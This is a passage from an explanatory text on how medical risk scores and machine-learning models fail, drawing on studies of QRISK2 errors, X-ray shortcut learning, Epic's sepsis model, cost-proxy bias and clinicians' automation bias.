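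Some of the errors dated from 2009, but TPP did not identify them until April 2016. GP leaders said that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracies for some months before TPP switched off the tool, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. TPP did so in May on the orders of the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. On 9 June the MHRA (2016) announced that the fault was fixed and described the overall risk to patients as low.

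About 260,000 to 270,000 patients had been given scores that were too high or too low. Most errors were small and mattered only if they moved a patient across a treatment threshold. NICE recommended offering statins above a risk of 10% (20% before 2014), so a patient with a true risk of 11% and a recorded risk of 9% could have missed treatment. Others may have taken statins they would not otherwise have been offered. The official statements include no count of any resulting heart attacks, strokes or side effects.

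Fixing the software took about two months, but reviewing the patients took much longer. Practices received lists of those affected, and untreated patients whose new risk was 20% or more had first priority. Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reports that about half of the practices had not opened their lists when NHS England checked. In 2017 TPP agreed to fund a payment of £6.50 for each affected patient. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) gave practices until the end of October, 16 months after the software was fixed, to complete the reviews and start any treatment.

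For some patients, nobody could work out what their risk would have been without treatment. If someone had been taking statins and now had a risk below 10%, the drug might have lowered that risk. In advice attached to the letter from Geddes, two of NHS England's clinical directors suggested telling these patients that their untreated risk was unknown. The patients could then stay on the drug or try stopping it.

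### Why publication was not enough

Publishing the rules helped people find and repair several of these faults. Researchers could refit NEWS with age without permission, and the Edinburgh group could apply the liver formula to its own patients. American hospitals could recalculate old kidney results without the race term.

Reading the formula would not have exposed every fault. Anyone can see that NEWS leaves out age, but it takes outcomes grouped by age to see how much this matters. The QRISK2 fault was in the link between the patient record and the formula, so even an expert could not have found it by reading the formula. The kidney formula's race term was visible, but doctors accepted it for two decades, and the difficulty was persuading people that something familiar was wrong.

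A routine check might have caught the QRISK2 fault years earlier, but nobody was responsible for doing one. In a few hours, a practice could have taken a random sample of patients, typed their details into the online version by hand and compared the results with SystmOne's. If one score in 20 was wrong, a sample of 60 patients would have had a 95% chance of including at least one error.

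## How learned models fail

In the QRISK2 case, the formula was correct, and the fault was in the software that supplied its inputs. A learned model can fail even when all its software works as intended. The training algorithm keeps any feature that improves the model's predictions, including features that predict the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Researchers call these features shortcuts. Because a shortcut can raise measured accuracy, ordinary tests may make a model that uses one look better.

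### Pneumonia X-rays from two hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a deep network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana, which had supplied no training images.

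The network did so well on the first test largely because pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other. The researchers labeled 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of NIH images as showing pneumonia. About 91% of the images with that label therefore came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the rest. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, had an AUROC of 0.861.

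The network received no hospital labels, but it could infer the hospital from the image. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from either one. Technicians put a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens often differed between hospitals. But the network could identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images may explain this.

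Knowing which hospital a patient came from does not help to rank patients within that hospital. The same network's AUROC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone.

To confirm the explanation, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network had an AUROC of 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

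Training a network on a single hospital's patients doesn't remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

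This was a research model, so it harmed no patients. But in Indiana, a threshold low enough to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases would have flagged 77% of the people without pneumonia, compared with 29% on the original test. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at just one of the two hospitals did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained, so moving a model to a new hospital doesn't always reduce its accuracy.

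### COVID-19 X-rays

During the pandemic, many groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Images of the new disease were scarce, so developers often took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another. A network could then label every image correctly by recognizing which collection it came from. Statistical corrections can't separate the effects of the disease from differences between the collections, because neither collection contains both positive and negative images.

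DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays and tested it on images from other hospitals. Because training involves some randomness, the same procedure can produce different models, so the researchers trained and examined hundreds of them, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Their university department reports that accuracy fell by half on the outside images (Allen School, 2021). They also trained networks on a collection from a single region, which they had expected to be less prone to shortcuts, and found a similar drop.

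They then used heat maps and image-generating networks to find out which features mattered. The networks often responded to text markers, the corners of the image or the position of the patient. Adebayo's tests showed that heat maps are weak evidence that a network is sound, but a map that highlights the corner of an X-ray is good evidence that something is wrong. Janizek warns that a network may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many.

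The researchers found these faults about a year after the first such networks appeared. DeGrave thinks doctors rarely or never used the networks in clinical care, since they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals installed one of the networks, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

Testing at other hospitals would not catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and the tube is visible in many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung". Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well at every hospital that tested it on old images, but miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

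### Asthma and death from pneumonia

Treatment can also mislead a model that uses ordinary tables. In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

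Another method in the project, which was less accurate but produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) explains in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the project's doctors thought this pattern was probably real, even though they considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. People with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often to intensive care. This care was so good that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive.

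The researchers used logistic regression instead of the neural network. Nobody had found the asthma pattern inside the network, but the researchers inferred that it must be there because the network had learned from similar data. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the network might contain similar patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women also received extra care, for instance, the network might have recommended sending them home.

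The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but it was simple enough that anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number. Choosing the right positive number is harder, because the records can't show how patients with asthma would have fared without prompt care. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data before training doesn't solve the problem, because related items such as wheezing could carry some of the same information. He recommends keeping the variable and correcting the trained model.

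About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model to 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Its curves showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The rule-based method had not revealed the last two patterns, so it was reasonable to worry about what else the network had learned.

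Even a readable model can grow too large to check. The same method used nearly 4,000 variables to predict hospital readmission, and Caruana and colleagues concede that experts can't examine every part of a model that size.

### Models that echo clinicians

Medical records reflect what clinicians are thinking even before treatment starts. A blood count ordered in the middle of the night, unlike a routine one, suggests that someone on the staff is worried. On average, patients with a normal white cell count taken at an unusual hour are less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count.

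Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict outcomes from records of what clinicians ordered. They trained deep networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The inputs were basic details about the patient and the hospital, plus the charges from the first day of the stay, with no vital signs, laboratory results or doctors' notes. A charge shows that someone ordered a test or a drug, but not what the test found.

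Models that used no measurements of the patient's body still came close to published models that used full records. Their AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital, compared with 0.95 for a full-record model, and 0.82 for a long stay, compared with 0.86. The comparison is rough because the full-record models came from a different study with different patients. The results show that a high AUROC is possible without these measurements, but they don't prove that the full-record models relied on clinicians' orders.

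A model that uses a doctor's orders as inputs can mislead that doctor. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition, the result is normal, and the doctor rules the condition out. The model may still report a high risk because the doctor ordered the test. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why, the new orders may raise the model's risk estimate further.

Information about a clinician's judgment can be useful to colleagues, as when CONCERN shows a nurse's worry to the rest of the team. But a doctor may mistake a model's output for a second opinion when it partly reflects the doctor's own judgment.

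### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, whose Deterioration Index did worse than NEWS at Yale, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small, rather than a neural network, but Epic kept the formula proprietary.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the cases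 it caught, so the alert might have led to earlier treatment in about one of every 38 flagged stays.

Much of the gap between the two sets of results came from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, a score that rises at 12:15 may look like a correct prediction, but it comes too late to help. The Michigan researchers left out scores recorded after a clinician intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about when sepsis begins.

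Michigan's result was not unusual. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. Nobody has shown how many patients the model harmed, and staff may have recognised many of the 1,709 cases it missed at Michigan. False alarms more likely did harm by taking up nurses' time and leading them to ignore alerts.

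The Michigan study appeared about three years after the model's release. Epic released a second version in 2022, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

### The second version

The second version uses boosted trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The table shows results with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases in each system. The last column shows the share of sepsis cases the study excluded because they began within the first hour, before a basic blood count was available.

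| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first in every system. On the same patients, the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The second version also depended less on clinicians having already acted. Its AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first relevant order.

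A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in the other three systems. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, probably far fewer. Nearly a third of Michigan's patients with sepsis were excluded. They had no reliable prediction before it began, because Epic advises against relying on early scores without a blood count. Even among the remaining patients, staff using these thresholds would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

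### When the patients change

A model can also get worse, or become a nuisance, at a hospital where it used to work. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

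Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the extra alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 admission. Nurses noticed the problem quickly because they could see the extra alerts, but a rise in missed cases would have been much harder to notice. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. These patients would probably have triggered more NEWS2 alerts too.

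*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a network for COVID-19 X-rays on two collections of patients from the University of Chicago. The AUROC was 0.76 on patients from the collection used to develop the network, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second collection, which ran until January 2022. The two periods overlap, so the passage of time may not be the only reason for the difference.

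### Spending as a stand-in for illness

A widely used American care-management algorithm predicted the wrong outcome, whereas the sepsis and X-ray models predicted roughly the right outcomes from doubtful evidence. Health systems used the algorithm's risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

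The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. Suppose two people have the same three chronic diseases. One sees doctors regularly and receives $10,000 of care a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and receives $6,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second person as less in need of help. Black patients were more often in the second person's position because they had less access to care.

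The harm was potentially large, since algorithms of this kind affected millions of patients. According to a summary of the study, the bias reduced the number of Black patients selected for extra help by more than half. Removing the bias would have raised the Black share of patients receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers found the fault by comparing the algorithm's scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in the same patients' records, which did not require understanding how the algorithm worked. The remedy is to train the algorithm on a better measure of need.

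### Which faults a short rule would share

A model's size and opacity explain only some of these failures. The table lists what would probably have happened if developers had fitted a short scoring rule to the same data.

| Fault | Would a short rule share it? | What size or opacity added |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital markers on X-rays | Probably not, because someone would have to choose the marker as an item | The network could use details that nobody had chosen |
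| Asthma seeming to protect patients | Yes, and logistic regression did | Nobody could check the network for similar patterns |
| Clinicians' orders standing in for illness | Yes, if an order earned points | Orders are hard to pick out among thousands of inputs |
| Epic's use of antibiotics and late sepsis times | Yes | Secrecy, more than size, kept outsiders from checking |
| Spending in place of illness | Yes | Very little |
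| A change in patients | Often | More inputs can change without anyone noticing |

The X-ray shortcuts are the clearest case of a fault that comes from the model's form. A network with seven million weights can learn to use a metal token in the image without anyone intending it, whereas a committee writing a scoring rule would never assign points for one.

Readable formulas help most when an item looks wrong to someone who knows the disease, as asthma did, and much less when the model was trained to predict the wrong thing. For example, a short score for predicting spending might give points for diabetes, heart failure and earlier admissions, which would all look sensible in a score for illness. A supervisor could find the fault more easily from one line of documentation stating what the developers trained the tool to predict.

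### Finding shortcuts before deployment

Developers could use several of these checks before a model reaches patients. A simple one is to test how well a much cruder model does with only the suspected shortcut. Zech and colleagues' hospital-only ranking ignored the images, but they added it only after outside reviewers had seen their analysis. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using the results they got from charge data as the minimum that models using hospital records should beat. A model that does no better may only be repeating what clinicians already suspect.

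When the data is in tables, developers can also fit a readable model to the same data and ask doctors about any surprising pattern, even if they plan to use a more complex model. This would have exposed the asthma problem, though it can't prove that the complex model has no other problems. The method doesn't work for raw images, so developers have to examine many cases and test the network on images from varied hospitals instead.

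A hospital can test a model silently, recording scores that nobody sees. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this with the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, before the health system decided whether to use it. They trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters, then recorded its predictions for 198,494 later encounters between March and August 2024.

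The AUROC varied with the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 under the definition based on federal quality reporting, 0.89 under the research definition used to train the model, and 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance. It also varied with which patients were included. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, most of whom were easy to identify as low-risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC under the research definition was only 0.75.

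Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model was relying on doctors' suspicions by keeping only the predictions made before doctors took particular steps, such as ordering blood cultures, intravenous antibiotics or a test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. Under the research definition, excluding predictions made after a blood culture or antibiotic order did not reduce the AUROC, but excluding those made after the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75. The model may have relied on doctors' suspicions, but the cut-off may also have changed which patients were in the analysis, because a measure of how often alerts were correct went up. The drop was much smaller in the four-system study, which is another reason for caution.

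Silent trials are easiest before a hospital depends on a model. Wong, Currey and their co-authors would have preferred to test both versions of Epic's model silently at the same time, but the hospitals were already using sepsis alerts and could not switch them off for the study.

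## Whether clinicians can catch a wrong output

Testing before deployment will not remove every fault, so some wrong outputs will reach doctors and nurses. Rudin expects them to catch more of these errors if the model is readable. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by deliberately giving people wrong outputs and measuring how often they correct them.

### Wrong inputs, wrong sums and wrong estimates

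A data entry error can make an output wrong. Suppose a nurse enters the breathing rate of the patient who scored 7 on NEWS2 as 12 instead of 22. The total falls to 5, and the patient gets an urgent review instead of an emergency assessment. The clear formula does not reveal the mistake, because 12 is a normal rate. But there are only seven readings, so a colleague can compare them with the patient in a few minutes. Nobody could do that for the 2,367 inputs of the Swedish ambulance model, although one wrong entry among thousands should usually change the result less than one among seven.

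The arithmetic can also be wrong, usually because someone made a mistake adding up points by hand, as on the Oxford ward. Calculating the score by computer prevents these errors. If the software itself is faulty, as it was with QRISK2, a clinician can find out only by calculating the result another way, which is easy for NEWS2 but usually impossible for a proprietary model.

Finally, the readings and the sum can both be right while the estimate of risk is wrong for a particular patient. To catch the error, the clinician has to know something that the tool leaves out or weighs badly. Nearly all the experiments are about this kind of error.

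### Pricing flats with a visible or hidden formula

The most careful test of whether a readable formula helps comes from outside medicine. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of flats, nearly all of them with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted price. Some also saw the model's formula, which used either two of the facts or all eight. The two-fact formula started from a constant and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

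In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 flats and were then tested on 12. For each test flat, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-item formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with an eight-item black box followed theirs. They should have followed them more, because on ordinary flats the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its prices.

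One of the last flats had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it counted bathrooms regardless of how few bedrooms there were. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every flat on their own before they saw the model. People who saw the model's formula and people who didn't corrected its mistakes about equally well. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't when there was no warning, but the two groups did not differ significantly when there was one.

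Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat. People who had worked out the model's price may also have found it hard to move away from that figure, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the gap appeared again in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's price.

### How far the flats result applies to medicine

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that experts, and people working in fields such as medicine, might behave differently. A nurse knows why a fast pulse matters and is responsible for the patient. A nurse who fills in the NEWS2 chart every few hours should also find it less distracting than a participant finds a new formula. But a nurse on a busy ward has little attention to spare, and adding up points might take some of it away from the patient. No experiment seems to have tested this.

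How the researchers designed the test is probably more relevant to hospitals. They read the formula, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and invented a flat that would trigger this error, which they note would have been harder with a black box. Studying the formula in advance helped them predict where it would fail, but being able to read it did not help the participants, who used it one case at a time. A committee reviewing a score can study it as the researchers did, but a nurse on a night shift uses it more as the participants did.

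### Biased diagnoses with and without heat maps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. They judged two cases without help, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

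Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each model.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty ranges from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit. The harm from the biased model was about four times the benefit from the standard one. At those rates, clinicians who saw only predictions would be better off with no model if more than about one output in five were biased.

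One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* explains that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these patients. To spot the bias, a doctor had to infer from the highlighted bone that the model was responding to age. A scoring rule with the same bias would have a line reading "aged 80 or over", which is much easier to question. But Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a rule, and doctors accepted the race term in the kidney formula for two decades even though it was just as visible.

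Heat maps add little even when the model is helpful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

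Clinicians may not examine explanations for long. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated fetal age from images with a model's help. They took an average of 17.2 seconds per image when they saw only the prediction and 19.6 seconds when they also saw an explanation, which was not a significant difference. By the end, they were less comfortable with using such a model in their own practice.

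### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led one to reject it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied it in 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms and classified each by BI-RADS category, the standard system for breast images. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

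| Radiologists | Right category after a correct suggestion | Right category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that very experienced radiologists, with more than 15 years of experience on average, still chose the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong AI suggestion. The display could also show a heat map, but this did not prevent the errors.

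These figures probably overstate the problem in daily work. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a tool in clinical use would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers. The two columns also describe different mammograms, so harder images may explain some of the gap. But a gap of about 60 points among inexperienced readers is too large to dismiss.

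Experience protected readers better in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of readings as unremarkable, but only 23.3% when a tool falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both cases. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the exact percentages are not reliable.

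A tool can also mislead by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A low NEWS2 total might reassure staff in the same way.

Wrong advice can also mislead doctors when they think it comes from a person. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If people defer to advice in general, a wrong points score could probably mislead them too.

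### Language models that give reasons

In results so far, physicians have often accepted wrong advice from language models, even though a model can explain its diagnosis in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to check than a heat map. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time when their first answer was wrong, and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time when their first answer was right.

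Supporting citations made the physicians more willing to accept both correct and wrong advice. With a citation, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. The physicians therefore seem to have treated a citation as a reason to agree rather than as something to check.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors saw a language model's answer and then its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the harm from biased answers, although the estimates were extremely imprecise.

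Training does not remove the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a language model's normal suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

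### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gave some clinicians a points score and others a learned model, with errors planted in both. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) came close in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*. They asked 51 cancer specialists to estimate how long three imaginary patients with advanced lung cancer would live, then showed them an estimate that supposedly came from a black-box algorithm. The researchers judged accuracy against the Lung Cancer Prognostic Index, an established guide to survival.

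The specialists' accuracy rose by 20.9 percentage points from 54.9%, which means many of them were willing to move their estimates towards a number without knowing where it came from. However, they recommended palliative care and advance planning about as often as before. Parikh and colleagues did not tell the specialists that the number came from a published index, and did not plant errors.

A better experiment would copy the design of the flats study. All the clinicians would see the same patients and estimated risks, but only half would also see the points behind the estimates. Some patients would have a condition that made the estimate badly wrong. The researchers could then measure how often each group noticed these errors and how often each group changed a correct estimate. Until someone does this, the claim that clinicians catch more errors with a scoring rule is a reasonable guess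 for wrong estimates and has better support for wrong inputs and wrong sums.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, who made the case for formulas in 1954, also gave the standard example of when to ignore one. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The prediction no longer holds, because a broken leg is too rare for the formula to include. NEWS2 similarly doesn't account for beta-blockers, which slow the heart. A patient taking one may be bleeding badly and still have a pulse of 85, which scores 0.

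A doctor who knows the chart can see that it has no line for drugs, and can allow for them. With a large learned model, the doctor may not know whether the patient's prescriptions are among the inputs. The doctor could then count a drug twice by adjusting for one the model already includes, or miss it by trusting a model that leaves it out. People can easily assume that a black box accounts for something it doesn't. In the flats study, people who could not see the formula seem to have assumed that the model took the unusual number of bathrooms into account. This happened to help them, because they expected a lower price and stayed closer to it.

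Meehl's example supports only occasional overrides, because most reasons for disagreeing with a formula are much weaker evidence than a broken leg. Suppose a rule sorts 100 patients into urgent and non-urgent and is right about 80. A doctor overrules it for 20 patients, chosen no better than chance. On average, the doctor corrects four mistakes and makes 16 new ones, so the number of right decisions falls from 80 to 68. If every mistake is equally bad, overriding helps only when the rule is wrong about more than half of the patients the doctor picks.

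An unnecessary review usually does less harm than a missed one. A doctor who thinks a review is worthwhile at a 5% risk should add one for a low-scoring patient whenever the risk seems higher than that, even though most of these reviews will be unnecessary. Cancelling an alert is more dangerous, because the patient may go without help. The College and NICE are therefore right to let clinicians' concern raise the response above the level the score indicates.

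In the flats study, people adjusted the model's prices for ordinary flats when they should have left them alone, and adjusted too little for the flat with too many bathrooms. The number of bedrooms was on the screen, so they had the information that justified a larger adjustment.

Ambulance dispatchers in the Swedish MADLAD trial may also have overruled their model too often. Spangler and colleagues estimate that the model's effect would have been larger if dispatchers had always followed it, with an odds ratio of 1.56 instead of 1.28, or about 72% correct choices instead of 68%, as judged by NEWS2. They made this estimate after the trial, and NEWS2 may not account for good reasons to overrule the model, such as knowing that a patient is alone. Spangler and colleagues also cite an earlier trial of an alert for cardiac arrest during emergency calls. The alert had no effect, which that trial's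 researchers attributed to nurses not acting on it.

If hospitals recorded overrides, they could learn which ones are justified. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues describe a health system where hospital doctors can mark whether they agree with a learned model's warning that a patient is likely to die. Comparing the doctors' answers with what happened to the patients would show whether the doctor or the model is usually right when they disagree.

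Asking clinicians for their own judgement before they see the output may help them notice an unusual fact that makes it wrong, as it seems to have done in the third flats experiment. It may also make a correct output useless, as in the Maastricht trial, where doctors almost never changed a plan they had already made.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians can correct a tool only while they can still do the task without it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to mark growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The centres still did some examinations without AI (Zhou, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can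 turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study did not randomise doctors or patients to the periods before and after, so something else may have changed between them. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The second group contained more men, who have more adenomas, but this should have raised the detection rate. Detection of advanced adenomas did not measurably fall (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

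A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
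|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had the tool. Their later rate of 36.3% did not show a lasting improvement after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss of skill is still possible.

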